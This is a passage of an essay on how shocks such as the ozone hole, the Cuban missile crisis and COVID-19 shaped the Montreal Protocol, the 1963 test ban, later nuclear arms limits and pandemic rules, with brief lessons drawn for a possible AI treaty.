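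European governments mostly settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to the country's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) estimate that American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban.

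Then the danger seemed to recede. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1982, American delegates to international talks said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols. The government changed course in 1983 and asked other countries to adopt an aerosol ban like its own, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The European Community refused, and the talks were still deadlocked at the end of 1984.

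Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but accepted no limits on CFCs. The conference also passed a resolution that, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains, authorized the UN Environment Programme to start negotiating a binding protocol. It set 1987 as the target year for adoption. Governments therefore had a forum and a target date two months before the ozone hole became public.

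Most people who followed the issue still gave a strong treaty little chance. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that few gamblers would have bet on success when the talks began, and that knowledgeable observers had long believed a treaty impossible (Benedick, 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). A negotiator has some reason to remember the odds as worse than they were, but the years of deadlock support his account.

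### Twenty-eight months

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* on 16 May 1985 that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling each southern spring to about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without visibly affecting ozone, which collapsed once the chlorine concentration passed about two parts per billion. But in 1985 nobody could show that CFCs were responsible, and some scientists suspected a natural cause.

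The main parties changed their positions by very different amounts.

| | Around 1984 | As formal talks began, late 1986 | Montreal, September 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | A worldwide ban on CFCs in most aerosols | A freeze, then cuts of up to about 95 per cent | Accepted a 50 per cent cut |
| European Community | No binding controls like the American ones | A freeze at most | Accepted a 50 per cent cut |
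| DuPont and the US industry | Against new controls | For an international limit on production | Supported the treaty |

In September 1986, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls, and DuPont then announced the same change of position. Formal negotiations did not begin until that December.

By the following spring, the American position was close to collapse. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, shows Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies reopening the debate over the science and opposing any cut beyond 20 per cent. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action, and Secretary of State George Shultz pressed for a decision by the president. On 18 June 1987, Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June, he had initialled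 every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The Archive calls what happened in between something of a mystery, but mentions Shultz's influence, an economic study and the Iran-Contra scandal, which had weakened the conservatives in the administration. If Reagan had decided differently that week, the United States might have asked for little more in Montreal than Europe was already offering.

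Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal on 8 September. They agreed to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries got ten extra years. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*, the first signatories were 24 countries and the European Economic Community.

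### How much the ozone hole mattered

The usual story is that the hole broke the deadlock. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the treaty as "spurred on" by the discovery. Maxwell and Briscoe, who call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", give the best account of how this could have worked. A hole is a more frightening image than a declining trend, and it brought back the journalists and campaigners who had lost interest after the aerosol ban. In 1986, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and officials at DuPont and the industry coalition concluded that strict American regulation was coming unless they acted first.

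Benedick, who wrote the best-known history of the negotiations, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), disagrees. In both the book and his testimony, he says the hole played little part in the negotiations. Most scientists at the time regarded it as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might not have been man-made. Thirty years of measurements over the middle latitudes, where most people live, had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss. He therefore describes the protocol as preventive action against a theoretical danger rather than a response to an event. In *The Battle of Montreal*, Militello (2019) likewise calls the British finding's effect on the negotiations negligible.

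The order of events supports Benedick on the science. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided the definitive evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. The flights were still under way as the delegates negotiated, and the first results came out about two weeks after the signing. By Benedick's account, the proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, too late for the delegates to have relied on it.

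The hole also did little to change Britain's position, although British scientists had found it. According to Benedick, the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team in 1985 for political reasons, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for the work instead. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, writes that Britain opposed regulation until after Montreal and that other members of the European Community outmanoeuvred it. He attributes the Community's change of position to the arrival of Green members in the German parliament in 1983.

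Other causes were at work before May 1985. The United States had wanted international controls since 1983, although weaker ones. In 1984, about 150 scientists began a joint assessment of the atmosphere, which gave rival governments a common set of facts. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives the leading role to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who supplied governments and manufacturers with information and helped them write their policies. Even DuPont's review in June 1986 did not depend on the hole. Its scientists ran the growth in CFC production through standard models and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

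These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick describes the arguments diplomats used with each other, while Maxwell and Briscoe describe the pressure on companies and officials in Washington. Between 1984 and 1986, the American demand grew from an aerosol ban to the near-elimination of CFCs, and the hole is plausibly part of the reason. Without the hole, the conference planned for 1987 would probably still have taken place and might have produced a freeze. It is hard to conclude more from a single case.

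The treaty was therefore less surprising than the 28 months suggest. In April 1985, a forecaster who noticed the Vienna resolution, the American change of policy and the joint assessment would have had good reason to give a treaty a fair chance, though one who looked only at the deadlock would have been badly wrong. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, similarly concludes that the ozone hole had an effect because institutions and proposals were already in place.

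### Costs, substitutes and trade

Sunstein's explanation for the treaty is that the United States stood to gain enormously from it. He reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars:

| Course of action | US benefits | US costs |
|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States makes the same cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

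Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths. The EPA estimated that there would be over five million of these by 2165 if nobody acted. The estimated benefit depends heavily on how one values lives saved in the distant future, but even a large error would leave it far above the costs.

The second row matters most for comparisons with other treaties. In the two-state game described earlier, a state that restrains itself alone is worse off than one that races. By these estimates, the United States would have gained $1,352 billion by cutting CFCs on its own, so it had no reason to cheat, whatever other countries did. It still wanted a treaty because production elsewhere would have grown. The EPA expected the ozone layer to lose 50 per cent by 2100 with no controls, 49 per cent with American cuts alone and 1.2 per cent with the protocol.

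Grundmann objects that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive, and that the treaty was reached despite long resistance from Reagan's government. The dates partly support him. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers finished its study in May 1987. It put the benefits of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at about 100 times the costs, and found a further 30 per cent cut worthwhile too. But the State Department had already set out the American position in November 1986, so the study could not have produced that position, though it may well have helped to save it in June 1987. The American figures also do not explain why European governments resisted for so long, since their citizens were at risk of skin cancer too. Sunstein suggests that these governments may have misjudged their own costs and benefits.

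Others point to DuPont. The Option Space says that the company had already developed profitable alternatives, which turned it from an opponent into a supporter. European producers suspected the same thing at the time. Maxwell and Briscoe found, however, that DuPont had identified promising chemicals in the 1970s but had made only limited progress with them when it changed sides in 1986. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still available, and only regulation could create a market. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, and DuPont could expect higher margins and fewer competitors in the new chemicals.

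The spending figures in Falkner (2005), *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, fit this account. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. It committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, after the treaty had made CFCs a shrinking business. The industry could support a treaty before it had a finished substitute, as long as it was confident that it could make one. DuPont was also less eager than its reputation suggests, wanting a transition of twenty to thirty years when the EPA was asking for ten.

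In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the economist Scott Barrett contrasts later climate agreements with the Montreal Protocol, which combined firm limits with trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose customers, and would lose more as other countries joined. Members had an incentive to enforce the ban because it also stopped producers from moving to non-member countries and exporting back to members. The treaty also reduced the risk of acting alone, since it would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must likewise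 enforce both participation and compliance.

Trade restrictions explain the treaty's spread better than its adoption. The United States included them in its proposal, but they could put little pressure on any country until many others had joined. They were also not enough to bring in China and India, the biggest developing countries, which joined only after members agreed in 1990 to help pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

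### From a partial treaty to a phase-out

The 1987 agreement would not have saved the ozone layer. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so halving production would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. In Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn't The Political Football* (2017), David Fahey, co-chair of the treaty's scientific panel, compares the agreement to building a brake pedal for a car that would still crash, but at a slightly lower speed.

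The negotiators expected to revise the treaty, so they set up expert panels to report regularly on the science, the economics and the available technology, and they made the controls easy to tighten. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

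In March 1988, within months of the treaty, an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs and halons were responsible for both this decline and the Antarctic hole. The models behind the treaty had been too optimistic. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in June 1990, members agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, added other chemicals to the treaty and created a fund for poorer countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to the start of 1996. Proof that CFCs caused the damage therefore had a quicker and clearer effect than the discovery of the hole, partly because governments already had a treaty to strengthen.

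Falkner argues that technology determined the pace of the phase-out as much as science did. In 1988, the industry did not expect to produce HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not harm ozone, commercially before 1993. A year later, DuPont planned to start by the end of 1990. Each advance made an earlier deadline look practical. By then ICI also saw a market for substitutes, and the European Community, which had resisted a 50 per cent cut, was pushing for a full phase-out.

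Some of the replacements caused new problems. Producers expanded their output of HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, although scientists warned as early as 1988 that one of the main ones might prove unacceptable. The Copenhagen amendment placed controls on HCFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them back. Benedick counts more than 90 controlled chemicals by 2005, up from eight in 1987, and every country has now ratified the protocol.

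Ozone depletion was an easier problem than most. A few companies made CFCs, consumers barely noticed the replacements, and no government thought its security depended on the chemicals. Carbon Brief quotes the researcher Stephan as saying that even under these favourable conditions the treaty took "considerable negotiating skill". He also warns that the optimism the treaty inspires about climate agreements may be misplaced. The same warning applies to an AI treaty if governments see military advantage in the technology.

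The 2022 scientific assessment, sponsored by the UN, the European Commission and US agencies, found that the ozone layer is on course to recover. If countries keep to the rules, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery will take this long partly because some of the CFCs released in the thirteen years before the treaty are still in the atmosphere.

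## Arms control after the Cuban missile crisis

Nuclear weapons are a harder case than CFCs, because governments believed their survival depended on them. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks nuclear war seemed close. The crisis ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. As Morgan (2023) explains in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, historians have come to see the outcome as a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to luck, although Kennedy's associates described it as a victory for skilful management. Less than ten months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests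 everywhere except underground.

### The test-ban talks before the crisis

The campaign for a test ban began in response to fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions in the open air. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. One American test in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

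In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year if the other nuclear powers did the same, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

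Underground tests were the main obstacle to a treaty. A small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". In January 1959, the Americans announced new data, which implied that many more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions. This made the problem look worse than it was, because the air force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

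The negotiators still came close. By the spring of 1960, they had agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests and to observe a moratorium on those. Their leaders only had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, perhaps at a summit in Paris in May. They lost that chance after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The general moratorium that had begun in 1958 collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Two of the three big East-West confrontations between 1960 and 1962 therefore made a test ban less likely.

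The gap over inspections narrowed at times but never closed.

| | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | About 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 at most |
| July 1963 | No new figure | None |

The figure of 20 came from the idea of inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If ten of these were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, seven inspections would have a 53 per cent chance of catching at least one, and three inspections a 27 per cent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 7 and 3 per cent. Neither side's number offered much certainty unless inspectors had intelligence about where to look. The dispute was probably as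 much about trust, and about what the US Senate would accept, as about detection.

A ban on atmospheric tests alone offered a way round this obstacle, because Western governments could detect those tests from outside the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had proposed such a ban in 1959. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the official record, the idea returned in August 1962 as a draft treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. Khrushchev continued to reject it. The United States had also created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. Goodby, who worked there on the test ban, writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the agency had a mix of expertise rare in governments at the time, and that its director advised the president. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had a proposal ready before the policy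 window opened.

### The ten months after the crisis

Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote at the end of the crisis that they wanted to return to arms control. On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev told Kennedy that, with Cuba settled, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He agreed to two or three inspections a year, believing this met an American offer. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets understood him to have offered two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

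Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that there had been a misunderstanding and that the United States had already reduced its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections. Khrushchev answered in January that he considered inspections unnecessary and had accepted a few only to reach an agreement. The Americans later reduced their demand to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three (*Towards a Test Ban*, The Harvard Crimson), and the talks were deadlocked again five months after the crisis.

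In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev and proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow. American officials were still worried about Dean's conversation. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, they instructed their ambassador to say, if the subject came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections.

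In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy called for an easing of Cold War tensions and a new effort on the test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Ten days later, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, because urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. The hotline required no inspections, and neither side had to give up any weapons. People now compare a US-China channel for AI incidents to it. On 2 July, Khrushchev said publicly that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

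Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately ruled out all inspections, even the two or three he had offered in December, and the negotiators turned to the draft of August 1962. The Americans gave up a clause that permitted peaceful explosions, and the Soviets accepted one that allowed a country to withdraw. Because most of the treaty had been drafted a year earlier, the three governments needed only ten days to agree on the text, which they initialled on 25 July and signed on 5 August.

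Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. In April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued that the United States could not keep its lead without testing in every environment. Burr and Montford think the treaty would have failed if the Chiefs had opposed it. The Chiefs agreed to support it on conditions that included continued underground testing and better American monitoring. On 24 September, the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

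### What the treaty left out

After the crisis, the superpowers agreed to a limited test ban, which each could check from outside the other's territory, but not to a comprehensive ban, which needed inspectors. The Soviet position on inspections was the same in July 1963 as in late 1961. A forecaster who gave "a test ban" little chance in September 1962 would have been right about the comprehensive treaty but wrong about the limited one. Forecasts of an "AI treaty" are ambiguous in the same way, since the term could mean a promise to report accidents or inspections of every large data centre.

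The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. They add that it helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. In August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests. France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

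Both arsenals kept growing. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile grew from a little over 3,000 in 1962 to roughly 40,000 in 1986.

The crisis may have made the Soviet build-up larger. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalls in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow* that the crisis settled the argument in favour of more and better strategic weapons. In the extract published in Time, he writes that whenever anyone objected in later years, somebody would be sure to say, "Remember Cuba?" He also recalls a normally calm deputy foreign minister saying that the country would never tolerate such a humiliation again. A defector's memory is not strong evidence, and the Soviet government had ordered the R-36, one of the main missiles of the build-up, before the crisis, in April 1962. But his account is plausible. The crisis made nuclear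 war more frightening, and it also showed the weaker side the consequences of its weakness. In the two-state game described earlier, these effects work against each other.

### Other causes of the test ban

Public fear of fallout helps explain why governments chose this particular treaty. An atmospheric ban dealt with what the public feared most, and years of campaigning helped win over the Senate. Fallout explains the timing less well, because people had been protesting about it since the 1950s and Khrushchev had turned down an atmospheric ban in 1959. The pressure probably did increase after the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962. Those tests may also have made a ban easier for the weapons designers to accept, since both sides had just collected a large amount of data.

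The split between the Soviet Union and China fits the date of the test-ban treaty better. Kennedy wanted a test ban largely to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and he worried most about China. In March 1963, he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Soviets feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. By July 1963, Chinese and Soviet leaders were quarrelling openly, and Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy around the time of the test-ban talks there. W. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator at the talks, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China. However, Khrushchev did not respond when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb.

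American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960. By late 1961, they had revealed how few long-range missiles the Soviets had, which was part of what Khrushchev had wanted to hide from inspectors. But satellites could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they did not help with the issue that blocked a comprehensive test ban. They became much more important once governments tried to limit missiles, which are easier to see.

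The direct evidence that the crisis mattered is in the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both gave it as a reason to try again for a test ban. Burr and Montford agree that it increased interest on both sides. It probably helps explain why Kennedy and Macmillan persisted after talks failed in early 1963. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban for about seven months after the crisis, and the crisis did not produce the draft treaty or his quarrel with China. The same treaty might well have come a few years later without the crisis, so it is easier to argue that the crisis sped up the treaty than that the treaty would never have happened otherwise.

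### From the test ban to limits on missiles

The Option Space describes the hotline and the test ban as scaffolding for two later agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and SALT I of 1972. Some evidence supports this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the idea with American allies in December 1962, weeks after the crisis. But Khrushchev showed no interest when Harriman brought it up in Moscow the following July. The National Security Archive (2019) places the decisive negotiations between August 1966 and January 1968. By then, China had tested a bomb, and the United States had dropped its plan for a nuclear force shared with its European allies, a plan the Soviets strongly opposed.

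SALT I was the first agreement to limit the two arsenals, and it came almost ten years after the crisis. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and a companion treaty restricted missile defences. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, so the agreement again required no inspections. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands.

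*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A similar argument applies to SALT I. A freeze in 1962 would have locked in a large American lead, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States. If Shevchenko is right that the crisis drove the Soviet build-up, it may have helped make SALT I feasible by making the two sides more equal, though that would have been a slow and dangerous route to cooperation.

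### The failure of the Baruch Plan

Hiroshima was a greater shock than the Cuban missile crisis, and it led to a much more ambitious proposal, which failed. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed tens of thousands of people. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were in place.

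The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the weapons banned and destroyed first. At the end of December 1946, less than seventeen months after the bombing of Hiroshima, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, describe the years after the Second World War as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race and considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. They attribute the failure of these talks to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on Soviet suspicion that Baruch's plan would make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and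 the plan would have required it to stop while the Americans kept their knowledge and, for a time, their weapons.

A vivid danger and a detailed proposal were therefore not enough to secure agreement on the Baruch Plan. The plan would have required the weaker power to admit foreign inspectors and give up its nuclear programme before it had caught up, while the 1963 test ban treaty required neither side to admit inspectors or destroy weapons. A treaty to stop the development of dangerous AI could resemble either one. It would be closer to the Baruch Plan if it required foreign inspectors in laboratories and froze one country's lead.

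### The lapse of nuclear limits

Inspections eventually became acceptable. In 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to let Americans inspect missile bases. New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, six times as many as Khrushchev would accept. Resistance to inspections, which had blocked a comprehensive test ban, was a soft constraint, but it took a quarter of a century to loosen. It later returned, as inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

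New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that President Vladimir Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the main limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Trump wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover China and all Russian nuclear weapons. China said it would not join disarmament talks at that stage, saying that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

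On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, as a possible sign of movement, that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate. Daryl Kimball calls the declaration useful but badly insufficient in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and adds that five nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

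The countries have not yet rushed to exceed the old limits. Russia says it will respect them as long as the United States does. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, estimates that all three powers are below New START's ceiling of 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The last official counts, from 2022, were 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, and he puts China at about 490. He proposes that each leader promise to stay under 700 while the others do, since the countries can count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, without inspections. A limit on warheads would be much harder to agree on. The United States has about 3,700 and Russia about 4,600, while China has just over 600 and is building more.

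The test ban of 1963 has no expiry date, and none of its original parties has tested in the atmosphere since. New START had a fixed term and allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. They would have needed a new agreement to keep its limits after February 2026, but relations between them were too poor to produce one.

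## What COVID-19 made possible and what it did not

COVID-19 did far more harm than the ozone hole or the Cuban missile crisis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within weeks, governments took steps that few people had thought possible in peacetime. But they took years to agree on joint rules, and many soon lost interest in paying to prevent the next pandemic.

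### Emergency action at home

China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, on 23 January 2020, a week before the WHO declared an international emergency. Many Western experts assumed that no democracy could do the same. Italy confined its whole population in the second week of March, and by early April about half the world's people were under orders or advice to stay at home. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, later told The Times that he and his colleagues had thought they couldn't get away with it in Europe. "And then Italy did it," he said. "And we realised we could." Their estimate of what was feasible changed within weeks, in large part because another government had acted first, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

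Spending limits loosened just as fast. On 25 March 2020, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a $2.2 trillion relief package. In 2009, during the financial crisis, a stimulus about a third of that size won only three Republican votes in Congress. By March 2021, US relief laws totalled about $5 trillion. Most of the measures were temporary. A larger tax credit for families helped bring child poverty down to 5.2 per cent in 2021, but Congress let the credit expire that December, and the rate rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022.

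COVID-19 vaccines came sooner than most experts had expected. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, set by the mumps vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, Moderna gave a volunteer the first trial dose nine weeks later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May, with a budget that grew from about $10 billion to roughly $18 billion. It paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that doses would be ready if the trials succeeded. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion.

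Money and urgency could produce COVID-19 vaccines so quickly only because much of the science was ready. Researchers had spent years on messenger RNA vaccines, and they had learned from work on MERS, a related coronavirus, which viral protein to target and how to stabilise it. As with the ozone treaty, the shock sped up something specialists had already prepared.

### Cooperation between states

The European Union managed one large joint measure quickly. In March 2020, Germany and the Netherlands opposed borrowing jointly with poorer members. On 21 July, all 27 governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together for a recovery fund. They already had shared institutions and a common budget, and most had a common currency. They also made the borrowing temporary.

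Worldwide cooperation on vaccines went worse. COVAX, a scheme that the WHO and two vaccine organisations set up in 2020, was supposed to buy doses for all countries and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half. Rich countries had made their own deals first, and by late 2020 countries with about 14 per cent of the world's people had reserved around half of the expected supply. COVAX also depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India held back exports in March 2021 when its own epidemic surged. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments knew that people in other countries would die because of the shortage, but they were accountable to their own voters.

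The World Trade Organization was also slow to act on patents. India and South Africa asked it in October 2020 to suspend intellectual property rules for COVID-19 products. Members agreed on a much narrower waiver in June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce.

### The rules after SARS and after COVID-19

SARS, another coronavirus, spread from southern China in late 2002 and killed 774 people before health authorities contained it in July 2003. Less than two years later, in May 2005, WHO members adopted a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and controlling outbreaks. The old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the new one, governments must report any event that could become an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the WHO can act on information from other sources. The reason for these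 changes was obvious, because China had concealed the SARS outbreak for months.

COVID-19 killed about 20,000 times as many people as SARS, yet the joint response took longer, so the size of a shock can't be what decides how fast states agree. Two other differences probably mattered more. WHO members had asked in 1995 for a revision of the International Health Regulations, so drafting was already under way when SARS appeared. The regulations also bind every member that does not opt out, whereas a new treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

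The 2005 revision also required little that countries would find hard to accept. It included no inspections, no penalties and hardly any money. Countries had until 2012 to build up their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, but only about a fifth said they had met that deadline.

In response to COVID-19, governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty by May 2024. They missed the deadline but adopted more modest amendments to the International Health Regulations that June. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as the first of its kind and legally binding. It leaves decisions about lockdowns and vaccine mandates to national governments.

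The agreement is still not in force, because negotiators left the hardest question, how to share pathogens and the products developed to fight them, to an annex. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to up to 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests, at least half of that as a donation. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have settled the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

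Negotiators have been working on the annex since July 2025 and missed their first deadline, in May 2026. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries insist on tying access to pathogens to a share of the benefits. They propose that samples and data stay in the country or region of origin, and that manufacturers sign a contract with the WHO before using them. Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejected the view that companies could get the sequences anyway, arguing that countries will share quickly only when they can see what they will get in return. At the September 2026 round, negotiators were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

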